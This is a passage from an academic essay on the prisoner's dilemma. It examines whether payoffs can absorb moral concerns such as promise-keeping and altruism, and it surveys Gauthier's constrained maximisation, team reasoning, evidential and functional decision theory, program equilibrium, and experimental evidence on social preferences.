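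Lehtinen distinguishes two arguments that are easily confused. The first is that players defect because defecting gives them higher payoffs and rational players maximise their payoffs. The second is that the payoffs for defecting are higher because the players defect. Binmore accepts only the second, while Lehtinen accepts only the first, arguing that what players do in a game cannot determine their payoffs in that same game.

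One reason is that players' choices in a game reveal very little about their preferences. Suppose Ann goes left or right, and Bob then picks one of two outcomes. After left, he can give Ann 2 and himself 4, or Ann 0 and himself 3. After right, he can give Ann 3 and himself 2, or Ann 0 and himself 3. Bob would take his 4 after left and his 3 after right, so Ann goes left to get 2 rather than 0. An observer who inferred her preferences from this choice might conclude that she likes the outcome worth 2 to her better than the one worth 3, when in fact she prefers the 3 but never had the chance to choose it.

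Lehtinen's other example, taken from the philosopher Daniel Hausman, uses characters from *Pride and Prejudice*. Darcy decides whether to propose to Elizabeth, and she decides whether to accept. He would rather she accepted than refused, but no choice of his could reveal this, because Elizabeth chooses between those outcomes. By definition, players in a game cannot choose for one another.

This problem only partly affects the prisoner's dilemma. Showing that defecting dominates requires knowing how Adam ranks defecting alone against mutual cooperation, and mutual defection against cooperating alone. He could settle both comparisons by his own choice once Eve's was fixed. But the game is a dilemma only if he also prefers mutual cooperation to mutual defection, and he cannot move from one to the other unless Eve changes her choice too. Hausman (2015), in *Taking the Prisoner's Dilemma seriously*,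 makes a similar argument against the revealed-preference view. He argues that the game represents each player as preferring the outcomes in which the other cooperates, and that behaviour cannot define that preference.

A defender of Binmore could say that payoffs record what Adam *would* choose if someone offered him the outcomes directly. Lehtinen accepts this reading, but he thinks it gives up the main attraction of revealed preference, which was that it relied only on what economists can observe. He also denies that it makes it true by definition that Adam defects. Adam would choose mutual cooperation over mutual defection if he could pick between them directly, and nobody thinks this proves he will cooperate in the game. Lehtinen in effect accuses Binmore of changing the game himself, because asking what Adam would do if he already knew Eve's choice also puts him in a different situation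 from the real game, where he does not know it.

That accusation is a little harsh. Binmore can use hypothetical choices to fill in the payoffs and then reason from the payoffs to the real game. But the second step needs a principle, and he supplies one when he says that Adam will defect *if he is consistent*. Lehtinen shows how ordinary expected utility can also supply this principle. If Eve cooperates with probability *p*, defecting gives Adam 3*p* + (1 − *p*) = 2*p* + 1 and cooperating gives him 2*p*, so defecting is better by 1 whatever *p* is. The conclusion is as firm as before, but it now rests on an assumption about rational choice as well as on the meaning of the payoffs.

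### Payoffs as preferences

Hausman instead treats utilities as indicators of *total subjective comparative evaluations*. These evaluations are comparative because they rank outcomes against each other, and total because the ranking takes in everything that matters to the player. They are subjective because they are states of mind, which combine with beliefs to explain what people choose. On this account, Adam's dislike of breaking promises is part of the reason he keeps one, while on Binmore's account his utilities only summarise what he would do.

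The two accounts agree on most of the charge. If Adam ranks mutual cooperation above defecting alone in his total evaluation, he is not in a prisoner's dilemma, whether a theorist learned this from his choices or from his reasons. Premises 1 and 2 then define the subject, and steps 3 to 5 follow as before. The accounts disagree about a player who has the preferences of the prisoner's dilemma and cooperates anyway. Binmore holds that this is impossible, while Lehtinen holds that it is possible but irrational, since the player has chosen a dominated option.

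| What the numbers represent | Can someone cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma? | Does a strong fidelity term end the dilemma? |
|---|---|---|
| What the player would choose | No, by definition | Yes |
| Everything the player prefers | Yes, but only by choosing what they like less | Yes |
| Money or other material payoffs | Yes, and it may be what they like best | No |

The last row explains much of the disagreement. Someone who describes an experiment as a prisoner's dilemma usually means the cash payments. In that sense Adam and Eve are still in the same game after they promise to cooperate, and cooperating may well be rational for them. Premise 1 is false of a table of cash payments, so the charge does not apply to it. But a proof about the cash game assumes people with particular preferences, so it cannot settle what people should do when all their preferences, including moral ones, favour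 defecting.

Binmore's view does more than Hausman's to close the debate, because it leaves nothing to discuss once the payoffs are specified, but it is also less secure. The charge of changing the game does not need it. A critic of payoff transformation who relies on Hausman's account gives up only the claim that cooperating in a true prisoner's dilemma is a contradiction in terms.

### Writing a broken promise into the outcome

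A fidelity term treats having 3 after breaking a promise as a different outcome from simply having 3. Binmore can't object that this is a trick and that an outcome should be only what a player ends up with, because he relies on the same move himself.

Sen described people who never take the last apple from a bowl. They take nothing from a bowl with one apple, but take one from a bowl with two. They seem to prefer no apple to an apple in the first case and the reverse in the second, which breaks the consistency rules of revealed preference. Binmore answers that the outcomes have been described badly, because someone who takes the last apple has an apple but has also been rude. Once the description includes the rudeness, the choices are consistent, since these people like apples enough to take one when doing so is not rude. If rudeness can be part of an outcome, so can breaking a promise, and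 a theorist who adds a fidelity term is modelling the players as Binmore recommends.

But a theorist who may always redescribe the outcomes can make any behaviour look consistent, so the consistency rules exclude nothing. Lehtinen notes that many authors have made this complaint. His own main worry is that someone who had only seen the choices would not know that the last apple was special. To redescribe the outcome correctly, the theorist has to know something about manners, and so about what goes on in people's minds, and the method was meant to avoid relying on such knowledge.

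Choices can mislead even when they look consistent. Lehtinen imagines a guest who loathes milk but drinks it because his hosts would think it very rude to refuse. An economist who recorded only whether he drank milk would take him for a regular milk drinker and be surprised when he refused it at home. Similarly, as long as someone is watching, a promisor who would hate to break his word makes the same choices as one who fears being found out.

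Binmore (2006), in *Why do people cooperate?*, suggests a way to tell a real preference from a convenient label. With enough parameters a theorist can fit a utility function to any behaviour, and Binmore asks why anyone should not dismiss this as a "tautological exercise". His answer is that it depends on whether the function predicts what people do in new situations. (He thinks that the functions economists have fitted to fairness experiments fail this test, which others dispute.)

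A fidelity term can meet the requirement. Suppose a promisor keeps his word when breaking it would gain him 4 and breaks it when the gain is 6. If the term subtracts a fixed amount for breaking a promise, that amount lies between 4 and 6, so we should expect him to break his word for a gain of 10 and to take the gain of 4 whenever he has promised nothing. If he passes up the 4 without having made a promise, something other than fidelity is holding him back, perhaps concern for the other party. The theorist has to decide what counts as a promise before seeing the choices, or the term can explain any result.

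Such a term is harder to measure than a taste for apples. An economist can offer people apples one at a time, but nobody can have the outcome "3 and a broken promise" without breaking a promise. Lehtinen raises a similar point about players who care whether they lost something through another player's uncooperative choice. It is hard to guess how much a betrayal matters to the person betrayed, and Bohnet and Zeckhauser tried to measure this by comparing betrayal with a draw from an urn of marbles.

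### The dilemma returns at higher stakes

A fidelity cost that dissolves one prisoner's dilemma may not dissolve another with larger payoffs. Suppose that Adam and Eve each have a fixed fidelity cost of 5, which is more than enough in the original game. If all the material payoffs are multiplied by 10 and they promise to cooperate again, their utilities are those in the table, with the cost of 5 already subtracted wherever a player breaks the promise.

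| | Eve cooperates | Eve defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Adam cooperates** | 20, 20 | 0, 25 |
| **Adam defects** | 25, 0 | 5, 5 |

The four utilities are 25, 20, 5 and 0, in the order that defines a prisoner's dilemma. They include Adam's and Eve's full dislike of breaking their word, and both players still do better by defecting. Each ends up with 5, less than the 10 they would have had by defecting without promising anything. With conditional fidelity, they lose nothing extra when both defect, so the utilities are 25, 20, 10 and 0, and the game is still a prisoner's dilemma.

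A higher fixed cost only raises the gain from cheating at which the dilemma returns. A cost that grows with that gain avoids this weakness, but players who have made no promise and care about nothing else still face the original dilemma.

So Binmore's definition is more than a verbal convenience. Even when all the players' scruples are included, the transformed payoffs can still have the order of a prisoner's dilemma. The game was meant to pose the question of what players should do in that case, and adding another scruple to the payoffs would again replace that question.

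### A dilemma that kindness does not remove

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about decision theory and the risks of artificial intelligence, illustrates this question with an example in *The True Prisoner's Dilemma* (2008). He calls the usual story of the two prisoners "fake" because it asks readers to pretend that they are entirely selfish. He argues that people have a sense of fairness and sympathy, so they do not really prefer going free while a confederate serves three years. When they see the standard payoff table, they look for ways to achieve mutual cooperation because they like that outcome best.

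In his version, four billion people have a fatal disease that only a substance called S can cure. Humanity can produce S only by working with an artificial intelligence from another dimension, which cares only about the number of paperclips in its own universe and can use S to make them. The two sides have never met before and will never meet again. Each has one chance to seize some extra S for itself, but doing so destroys part of the supply.

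| | The machine cooperates | The machine defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Humanity cooperates** | 2 billion lives, 2 paperclips | no lives, 3 paperclips |
| **Humanity defects** | 3 billion lives, no paperclips | 1 billion lives, 1 paperclip |

These are the numbers from Binmore's table, in billions of lives for one side and in paperclips for the other. Concern for others no longer leads to cooperation, because a person who wants to save as many lives as possible prefers 3 billion to 2 billion and 1 billion to none, and so defects. Sympathy for the other player gives no reason to cooperate either, since Yudkowsky specifies that the machine feels neither pleasure at gaining paperclips nor pain at losing them. If both sides reason this way, humanity saves 1 billion people when it could have saved 2 billion.

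The economist Robin Hanson commented that payoffs are supposed to cover everything a player cares about, and that most textbooks say so but students still misunderstand this. Yudkowsky replied that this was his complaint, since telling students that the numbers are utilities has little effect while the example uses money or years in prison. So they agree on premise 1 but disagree about how to teach it. The example doesn't show that defecting is the right choice, and Yudkowsky pointed out in the same discussion that he had not said he would defect.

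Yudkowsky compares the outcomes while "leaving aside the actions that produced" them, so a fidelity term could still matter if humanity had given its word. The term would have to outweigh a billion lives, because that is what humanity would give up by keeping its word if the machine kept its own. Someone who thinks no promise to a maker of paperclips is worth that much has a reason to cap the value of fidelity, and with any cap, some games will remain prisoner's dilemmas.

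### Altruists who care about each other

Humanity and the machine have nothing in common, but Tilley shows that two people who care about each other could be in the same position.

Tilley's players, Hester and Lester, value money at face value and care about each other's money as well as their own. His figures fit a story in which each can either keep $20 or give it to the other. If both keep it, each has $20. If only one gives, the giver has nothing and the other has $40. If both give, each has $19, as if the exchange cost each a dollar. The last two columns show Hester's utility when she weights both people's money equally, and when she gives her own a weight of 0.45 and Lester's 0.55.

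| | Hester's money | Lester's money | Equal weights | 0.45 and 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only Hester gives | $0 | $40 | 20 | 22 |
| Both keep | $20 | $20 | 20 | 20 |
| Both give | $19 | $19 | 19 | 19 |
| Only Lester gives | $40 | $0 | 20 | 18 |

With the unequal weights, Hester does better by giving, whether Lester keeps his money (22 against 20) or gives (19 against 18). Lester has the same weights and reasons the same way, so both give and each has $19. This is a prisoner's dilemma in which giving is the defecting move. Two selfish people would both have kept their money and had $20 each.

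A prisoner's dilemma cannot arise if both players give equal weight to each person's money. In every prisoner's dilemma, the players disagree about the two lopsided outcomes, since what is best for one is worst for the other. Players who weigh the money equally agree on the value of every outcome. Tilley concludes that altruism in general does not rule out prisoner's dilemmas, but that this exact form does if both players have it.

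Tilley says this remedy is fragile. The same sums can trap people who favour themselves slightly. Suppose each player can either leave a shared pot alone or grab from it. If both leave it alone, each gets $20. A lone grabber takes all $40, and if both grab, they damage the pot and get $19 each. A player who puts a weight of 0.55 on their own money and 0.45 on the other's values the outcome where neither grabs at 20, grabbing alone at 22, both grabbing at 19, and being the only one not to grab at 18. At weights of 0.51 and 0.49 the dilemma disappears, but it returns if mutual grabbing leaves them $19.70 each. However close the weights come to equality, a small enough loss from mutual grabbing brings the dilemma back.

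A commenter on Yudkowsky's post reached the same result by choosing the utilities first and working back to the payoffs. For players who care twice as much about themselves as about each other, mutual cooperation could give each player 3, mutual defection could give each 1, and a lone defector could gain 10 while the cooperator loses 5. Their utilities are 5 for the lone defector, 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for the lone cooperator. The method fails only when players care about each other as much as about themselves.

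Tilley concludes that there are probably plenty of real prisoner's dilemmas, because people are altruistic to some degree but seldom to exactly the degree that would rule such dilemmas out. His examples show that these cases are possible for almost any altruist, but not how often real people meet payoffs of the required shape, which depends on the world as well as on the weights. Even equal weights do not guarantee a good result. In another of Tilley's games, selfish players are sure to get $9 each, while perfectly impartial players have two equally good ways to coordinate, and if they fail to match, one gets $10 and the other gets nothing.

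### Small concerns and large effects

Other economists have started with a prisoner's dilemma in material payoffs and checked whether it is still one in utilities. Flôres and Horowitz (2005), in *Beyond Indifferent Players*, find that for broad classes of utility functions no matching dilemma exists, and that even a little altruism or enmity can remove it. This is compatible with Tilley, who starts with a concern and looks for a material game in which the dilemma survives, because a concern can end the dilemma in one material game but not in another.

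Even a small concern for the other player could be enough to change the game. If defecting alone paid 2.1 instead of 3 in the original table, an altruist who gave the other player's payoff a weight of just over 0.05 would prefer mutual cooperation to defecting alone, and the game would no longer be a prisoner's dilemma. An observer who sees only the material payoffs may therefore be wrong to call a situation a prisoner's dilemma, even when the players are nearly selfish.

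Enmity can also end a dilemma, but without making anyone cooperate. Jamison (2011), in *Games with Synergistic Preferences*, starts from a material game in which each player gets 0 for mutual cooperation, −6 for mutual defection, 3 for defecting alone and −9 for cooperating alone. He then lets players care about each other's final utility. One type's utility is half its own payoff plus half the other's utility. When two players of this type meet, cooperation dominates. Another type enjoys doing better than its opponent, and its utility is a third of its own payoff minus two thirds of the other's utility. When this type meets a selfish player, both defect and the selfish player gets −6. The envious player's utility is 2, compared with 0 for mutual cooperation, because it enjoys the selfish player's loss. Mutual defection is no longer worse than mutual cooperation for both players, so the dilemma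 is gone, but both still defect, as two selfish players would.

Two agents that put promise-keeping above every other good can still face a prisoner's dilemma, even though no stakes are high enough to tempt them away from it, if each cares only about keeping its own promises. Suppose two such haulage firms share a loading dock. If both limit their use of the dock, each can make 20 of the deliveries it has promised. If only one does, the other makes 30 and the restrained firm makes none. If neither does, each makes 10. The firms promise each other to hold back. Counting that promise, each firm keeps 21 promises if both hold back, 30 if it alone breaks the agreement, 10 if both break it, and 1 if it alone holds back. Both firms therefore break the agreement, because doing so lets each keep more promises to its customers whatever the other does. If each instead wanted as many promises kept as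 possible, no matter who had made them, the total would be 42 when both held back and 31 when only one did, and both would hold back.

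## Ways to cooperate that leave the payoffs alone

The two haulage firms rank promises above everything else and still break their agreement, because their utilities are ordered as in a prisoner's dilemma. Some philosophers and economists think that such players can have good reason to cooperate. Their proposals leave the utilities as they are and dispute the rule for choosing based on them. Under that rule, Adam treats Eve's choice as something he cannot affect and picks whichever option has the higher utility for him. From here on, the numbers in the original table (3 for defecting alone, 2 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating alone) are utilities, so they already include any scruples the players have.

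### Acting as if one had other preferences

In a 1974 essay, Amartya Sen compared the ranking of outcomes in the prisoner's dilemma with two others, either of which he thought a moral person might have. Macintosh (1991) sets out all three in *Co-operative Solutions to the Prisoner's Dilemma*.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance | Other-regarding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | defecting alone | mutual cooperation | mutual cooperation |
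| Second | mutual cooperation | defecting alone | cooperating alone |
| Third | mutual defection | mutual defection | defecting alone |
| Worst | cooperating alone | cooperating alone | mutual defection |

Someone with the other-regarding ranking cooperates whatever the other player does, while two players with the assurance ranking are in an assurance game. Sen suggested that players need not have either ranking, but can keep their own and act *as if* they had a moral one. If Adam and Eve both do so, each gets 2 instead of 1. Peacock notes that Sen stresses that cooperators do better by their "true" preferences when they follow a moral rule.

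The improvement depends on both of them acting this way, but Adam controls only his own choice. By his true ranking, he does worse by 1 if he cooperates, whatever Eve does. Macintosh argues that he therefore has no reason to adopt the other-regarding ranking by himself, or to act as if he had. If Eve has not done the same, she can exploit him, and if she has, he would do better to exploit her. The assurance ranking protects him from a known defector but gives him no reason to start cooperating. Under that ranking, each player would cooperate if the other were going to, but when neither can see the other's move, knowing this doesn't tell them what the other will do.

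Sen concluded that people should raise one another to have moral preferences, or to act as if they had them. That may be good advice for a community, but it doesn't give Adam a reason to cooperate with Eve if neither of them was raised that way.

In *Rational Fools* (1977), Sen contrasted two ways of departing from self-interest, sympathy and commitment. *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012) quotes his example. If knowing that others are being tortured makes you sick, your concern is sympathy. If the knowledge does not make you feel worse off, but you think the torture is wrong and are ready to do something to stop it, your concern is commitment. Sympathy fits easily into a payoff table, as the altruist's weight *a*. Commitment, in Sen's words, "drives a wedge between personal choice and personal welfare". He thought a single ranking of preferences could not capture this, and that a theory of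 choice also needs rankings of preference rankings, so that it can describe someone who prefers not to act on some of her preferences.

Commitment leaves Adam in a prisoner's dilemma if his utilities measure only his welfare, but on Hausman's and Binmore's accounts the payoffs already include commitment. Cudd's *Commitment as Motivation* finds a related difficulty in Sen's idea that some commitments displace a person's own goals. If the motive comes from outside the person, the act doesn't express her agency, and if it comes from within, it hasn't displaced her goals. Cudd responds with a broader theory of agency. A defender of Sen needs something similar, because otherwise commitment becomes another term in the payoffs.

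Macintosh objects to giving an agent two rankings. Suppose Adam keeps his prisoner's dilemma ranking of outcomes and adds a moral ranking of actions that depends on what Eve does. He then prefers defecting alone to mutual cooperation by the first ranking and has the opposite preference by the second. Making the moral ranking stronger does not help, because mutual cooperation then appears in two places on one list. Macintosh says such an agent "is conflicted, not moral."

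### Gauthier's constrained maximiser

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Gauthier and others think the prisoner's dilemma reveals something important about morality. Gauthier tried to show that rational players with ordinary prisoner's dilemma utilities will keep an agreement to cooperate. According to Macintosh's *Two Gauthiers?*, Gauthier's book *Morals by Agreement* aims to justify morality from instrumental rationality alone, meaning the pursuit of whatever ends a person already has.

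Gauthier compares two kinds of people. A *straightforward maximiser* always chooses the act with the highest utility. A *constrained maximiser* cooperates with others of the same kind and defects against everyone else, including people who would cooperate with anybody. If people can see which kind they are dealing with, two constrained maximisers get 2 each, while a straightforward maximiser gets only 1 from either kind. Constrained maximisers therefore do better. Gauthier adds that an act is rational if it comes from a disposition that it is rational to have. So Adam acts rationally when he cooperates with Eve, although defecting would give him 3.

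Gauthier does not assume that people can see each other's dispositions perfectly. He says that they are *translucent*, so that others can often, but not always, tell what they intend. The table shows how translucent they would have to be. Suppose a share *q* of the population are constrained maximisers, and two of them recognise each other with probability *r* and otherwise both defect. With probability *m*, a constrained maximiser mistakes a straightforward one for a fellow cooperator and ends up with 0 while the other gets 3. On average, the constrained maximiser gets 1 + *qr* − (1 − *q*)*m* and the straightforward one gets 1 + 2*qm*. Constraint pays when:

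*r / m > (1 + q) / q*

Recognition has to be more than three times as likely as being fooled if half the population are constrained maximisers, and more than eleven times as likely if only a tenth are, so constraint is least advantageous where it is rare.

Binmore calls the belief that people can reliably signal their dispositions the "Transparent Disposition Fallacy". He finds it in Gauthier and in the economist Robert Frank, and says that Darwin had already considered and rejected it. His argument against it is that any newspaper contains many stories of successful deceit. These show that *m* is above zero, but Gauthier's argument can survive some deceit, and newspapers do not report how often people judge one another correctly. Binmore's objection is stronger when people can gain by faking. As Parfit (2001) points out in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, the best position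 is to look trustworthy without being so, and this gives people a reason to get better at deceit, which raises *m*. A fidelity term has the same weakness in the promise game, because the truster has to tell whether the promisor's *c* exceeds 1.

The formula also takes the share of constrained maximisers as given. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, refines Gauthier's argument to allow for accidental exploitation and for limits on how translucent people are, but still finds it defective as an account of strategic choice. Franssen suggests the argument may apply only to a single actor who enters a population of simple rule-followers. If everyone else is choosing a disposition too, Adam cannot take *q* as given.

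### From a useful disposition to a rational act

If transparency is perfect, the truster in the promise game sees that the promisor is a constrained maximiser and relies on him. He must then choose between 2 for keeping his word and 3 for breaking it. Macintosh calls this the *compliance problem*. Before she relied on him, the disposition was worth having because it raised his payoff from 1 to 2. Once she has relied on him, a defector's disposition would serve him better. By Gauthier's own test, that disposition is now the rational one to have, so breaking the promise is rational. A truster who knows this will not rely on him, so he gets 1, as a straightforward maximiser would.

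Gauthier could suppose that the disposition is irrevocable. The promisor would then keep his word, but Macintosh argues that the disposition would only force him to cooperate, not make cooperating rational.

Parfit attacks the same step with an example about threats. Two people live on a desert island, and each can see what the other is like. One keeps threatening to set off a bomb, hoping to enslave the other. The other can stay free only by becoming someone who ignores threats, and he does. Then, in a momentary lapse, the first threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut.

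Gauthier at first held that it is rational to act on a disposition if we acquired it because we reasonably believed that it would make our lives go better. This implies that the threat-ignorer should refuse to hand over the coconut even though he will die, a conclusion Gauthier once accepted. He later required that we still have reason to believe that acquiring the disposition made our lives go better. Parfit replies with a case in which the disposition saved the threat-ignorer's life some years ago, so it has done him more good than harm. Gauthier's revised view then implies that he should still refuse, even if a rescue party has just landed and he would otherwise soon be free.

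A third version requires that *having* the disposition makes our lives go better now. This gives the sensible answer about the coconut, but it undermines Gauthier's case for keeping promises. In Parfit's view, Gauthier shows at most that trustworthiness serves our interests while we are negotiating agreements. Someone who can break a promise secretly and swiftly would do better to lose the disposition for just long enough to break it. The reply that a trustworthy person cannot lose the disposition doesn't help, because a threat-ignorer who cannot bring himself to hand over the coconut is still acting irrationally.

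Parfit and Macintosh both accept that it can be rational to acquire a disposition to cooperate, but they deny that this makes it rational to act on that disposition. In another of Parfit's examples, borrowed from the economist Thomas Schelling, a robber threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, so that threats are useless. Taking the drug is rational, but it is still irrational for him to then burn his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them.

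Gauthier also argued that, by the standard theory of self-interest, people should stop believing that theory and believe his, because those who do so fare better. Parfit reports Shelly Kagan's objection that if the standard theory is true, Gauthier's is false, since the two contradict each other, and if the standard theory is false, its implications are no evidence for Gauthier's. Gauthier later dropped the appeal to the standard theory and argued directly from the benefits of accepting his own. Parfit answers that the benefits of holding a belief may be a reason to acquire it but are not evidence that it is true.

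Macintosh's own solution is for Adam to change his preferences. Adam will do better by his present preferences if he acquires new ones, so it is rational for him to acquire them and then to act on them. The new preferences rank defecting first when the other player is likely to defect, or would cooperate with or defect against anybody, and otherwise favour cooperating with players who have the same conditional preferences. Because the condition refers to the other player's preferences and not to their choice, neither player has to wait for the other to begin. Macintosh admits that people may not be able to control what they want, and that it is unclear how getting 2 could satisfy a preference that Adam has given up.

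This solves the compliance problem by returning to payoff transformation. When Adam cooperates, he is maximising his new utilities, and his game with Eve is no longer a prisoner's dilemma, so Binmore's charge applies to it. The argument for cooperation now rests on an earlier choice about which preferences to have, made in a larger game.

### Asking what "we" should do

Team reasoning changes who does the reasoning. Its supporters usually introduce it with the Hi-Lo game, which contains no temptation to cheat. Adam and Eve each choose High or Low without conferring.

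| | Eve: High | Eve: Low |
|---|---|---|
| **Adam: High** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Adam: Low** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Almost everyone thinks it is obvious that both should choose High. Colman (2022), in *Team reasoning cannot be viewed as a payoff transformation*, explains why standard game theory cannot justify this conclusion. Adam should choose High if he has reason to expect Eve to, but she has reason to choose it only if she has reason to expect him to, so the reasoning is circular. Both choosing High and both choosing Low are equilibria, and the rules of individual choice don't select between them.

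According to Colman, the best-known theories of team reasoning, by Robert Sugden and Michael Bacharach, solve this by switching from "I" to "we". Each player looks for the combination of choices that is best for the group and, if there is exactly one, does their part in it. In Hi-Lo, that means choosing High. In the prisoner's dilemma, if the pair adds up its members' utilities, the total is 4 for mutual cooperation, 3 if only one defects, and 2 for mutual defection, so each player cooperates. Nobody's utilities have changed. Adam knows that he would get more by defecting, but he is asking what is best for the pair.

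The answer depends on what counts as best for the group. If the payoff for defecting alone were 5 instead of 3, the total would be highest when exactly one player defected, but maximizing the total wouldn't settle which player that should be. A team could care about equality as well, but then the theory needs an account of how a team's preferences come from those of its members. This would be especially hard for humanity and the paperclip maker, since there is no obvious exchange rate between lives and paperclips.

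Team reasoning also doesn't protect a player whose partner reasons as an individual. If Adam reasons for the team and Eve reasons for herself, he gets 0 and she gets 3. Colman argues that a player cannot rationally choose whether to think as "I" or as "we", because it is unclear which agent would be making the choice. So the theory can be used to work out what a team member should do, but not to show that a player who thinks as an individual should join the team.

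What the payoffs mean also matters for team reasoning. In Hi-Lo, a team reasoner's choice of High fits the utilities in the table. Team reasoning can offer a solution to the prisoner's dilemma itself only on an account of payoffs like Hausman's, because Binmore's rules out cooperation there by definition. Colman defines utilities by choices, which causes no problem in Hi-Lo but makes it hard to apply team reasoning to the prisoner's dilemma.

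Colman also mentions Berge equilibrium, which drops the assumption that players maximise their own utility. Instead, each player makes the choice that is best for the other, given what the other is doing. Mutual cooperation is the only Berge equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma, because either player would lower the other's utility from 2 to 0 by defecting. The concept does not solve Hi-Lo, since both players choosing Low is also a Berge equilibrium.

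### Copying the choices without the reasons

The philosopher Hein Duijf argued that if changing the payoffs could always produce the same choices as team reasoning, there might be no need for a new kind of agent. Colman's article is a reply to this argument.

Duijf first showed that the usual transformations fail. In Hi-Lo, the two players always get the same amount, so inequity aversion changes nothing. Altruism multiplies every number by the same factor, which leaves both equilibria in place. Duijf also showed that Rabin's model of kindness cannot rule out the outcome in which both choose Low. He then proposed a less familiar transformation, in which a player cares about the group actions that he takes part in. Its formula is:

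*utility = γ × own payoff + δ × best team result still possible given one's own choice*

In the original table, with the team result as the sum of the two payoffs, the best result still possible if Adam cooperates is 4, and the best still possible if he defects is 3. His transformed utilities are:

| | Eve cooperates | Eve defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Adam cooperates** | 2γ + 4δ | 4δ |
| **Adam defects** | 3γ + 3δ | γ + 3δ |

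When δ is greater than γ, cooperating is better in both columns, and High is dominant in the Hi-Lo table above. Duijf proved that when γ is 0, a player with this utility function makes the same choice as a team reasoner in every game with a single best group action. He concluded that team reasoning can be viewed as a kind of payoff transformation.

Colman does not dispute the mathematics but finds the psychology odd. A player who chooses Low while the other chooses High values the result as if both had chosen Low, and Colman asks why anyone would think like that. He points out that the quantity multiplied by δ is the one that team reasoners maximise, so the formula gives the team's answer because that answer is already built into it.

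His main argument is a theorem. Take any game and any theory that predicts what each player will choose. Give every player a utility of 1 if all the players make the predicted choices, and 0 otherwise. Each player can then do no better than to make the predicted choice, and the players follow the theory by ordinary individual reasoning. For a theory that predicts cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, the table becomes:

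| | Eve cooperates | Eve defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Adam cooperates** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Adam defects** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

If Eve cooperates, Adam gets 1 by cooperating and 0 by defecting. If she defects, he gets 0 either way. So cooperating is never worse and sometimes better, which game theorists call *weak dominance*. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium, since neither player can gain by switching alone, so Colman's claim that the predicted outcome is the only equilibrium is a slip. Giving each player 1 for making their own predicted choice, whatever the other does, repairs the proof.

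| | Eve cooperates | Eve defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Adam cooperates** | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| **Adam defects** | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |

Cooperating is now strictly better for both players, and mutual cooperation is the only equilibrium.

The same method works for a theory that predicts mutual defection, or one that predicts that the older player will cooperate and the younger will defect. Since a transformation can reproduce any prediction, finding one that reproduces those of team reasoning is no evidence that team reasoners are really individuals with unusual preferences. Adam and Eve may both cooperate, Adam because he asked what was best for the pair and Eve because she would hate to break her word. A table that gives each of them 1 for cooperating leaves out this difference.

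This does not make every transformation empty. Colman's recipe needs the theory's answer for each game before it can assign numbers, while Duijf's formula applies one pair of weights to many games and so makes its own predictions. A player whose δ is 1.5 times his γ cooperates in the original table but would defect if defecting alone paid 3.5 instead of 3, although a team maximizing its total payoff would still want him to cooperate. An experiment could test for this switch.

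Colman also objects that payoff transformation changes the game. If the numbers in the Hi-Lo table are utilities, team reasoning still recommends High in that game, while a transformation replaces it with a different game and solves that one. Duijf started from material payoffs, which can legitimately be transformed. Colman replies that such transformations are meant to reveal what players actually prefer, but Duijf designed his to produce a game with a different structure.

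### Reasons that depend on how the other player reasons

Another group of proposals keeps the utilities and the individual agent but drops the assumption that Adam should treat Eve's choice as independent of his own. Under *evidential decision theory*, he should choose the act that would be the best news about the outcome. Under its main rival, *causal decision theory*, only what his act brings about matters. Suppose Eve resembles Adam, so that she will cooperate with probability *x* if he cooperates and *y* if he defects. Cooperating then gives him 2*x* on average and defecting gives him 2*y* + 1, so on the evidential view he should cooperate if *x* exceeds *y* by more than one half. Hammond (2008) shows that players who reason this way can sustain cooperation in a game with many identical players, even though cooperating is strictly dominated. He calls this thinking "quasi-magical" because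 the players act as if their behaviour affected what others do without believing that it does.

This requires a strong correlation between Eve's choice and Adam's. In an older argument, the correlation is perfect because both are assumed to be fully rational, to know this, and to face the same problem, so they must reach the same answer. Under functional decision theory, a more recent proposal, Adam should choose as if he were settling the result of a line of reasoning that he and Eve both carry out. Eve then has to reason in the relevant way, and a similar background or temperament is not enough. Evidential and functional decision theory differ in the promise game. Once the truster has relied on the promisor, his choice is no longer evidence about what she will do, so on evidential reasoning he should take the 3. Under functional decision theory, keeping his word can be the right choice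 if she relied on him because she had correctly worked out what his reasoning would lead him to do.

Computer programs can have much better information about each other. In *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*, by LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, each player is a program that reads the other's source code before choosing. The simplest cooperative program, CliqueBot, cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, so two versions that behave identically but differ in their text will defect against each other. FairBot cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate with each other because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem, which says that if a formal system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, the system can prove the statement itself. From FairBot's rule, the system can prove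 that two FairBots will cooperate if there is a proof that they will, so it can prove that they will cooperate. PrudentBot also requires a proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. It therefore cooperates with itself and with FairBot, and defects against a program that cooperates with everyone. Neither FairBot nor PrudentBot ever cooperates with a program that defects against it.

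The payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma also stay the same when players choose programs whose moves can depend on each other's code. LaVictoire and colleagues note that in 1987 Binmore had considered players who exchange their code and still thought cooperation irrational. Mutual cooperation also requires the other program's code to be readable and its move to depend on the code it reads. An unconditional fidelity term has neither requirement. If it is strong enough, Adam will keep a promise even to a stranger who reasons in a completely different way and whose mind he cannot read, though the stranger may exploit him.

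## What experiments show about people's preferences

If Adam's payoffs included a strong fidelity term, he would keep his word to any stranger. Whether people have such terms, or put weight on fairness and on other people's payoffs, is a question of fact. Economists call these concerns *social preferences*, and many think laboratory games have shown that people have them and how strong they are. Binmore thinks the evidence is much weaker than it looks.

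A utility function with enough parameters can fit any behaviour, so Binmore asks whether a function fitted to one set of choices predicts others. He thinks social preferences fail this test in three ways. People play the same game differently as they gain experience, people in different societies play it differently, and he knows of no successful prediction of how people from the same society will play other games.

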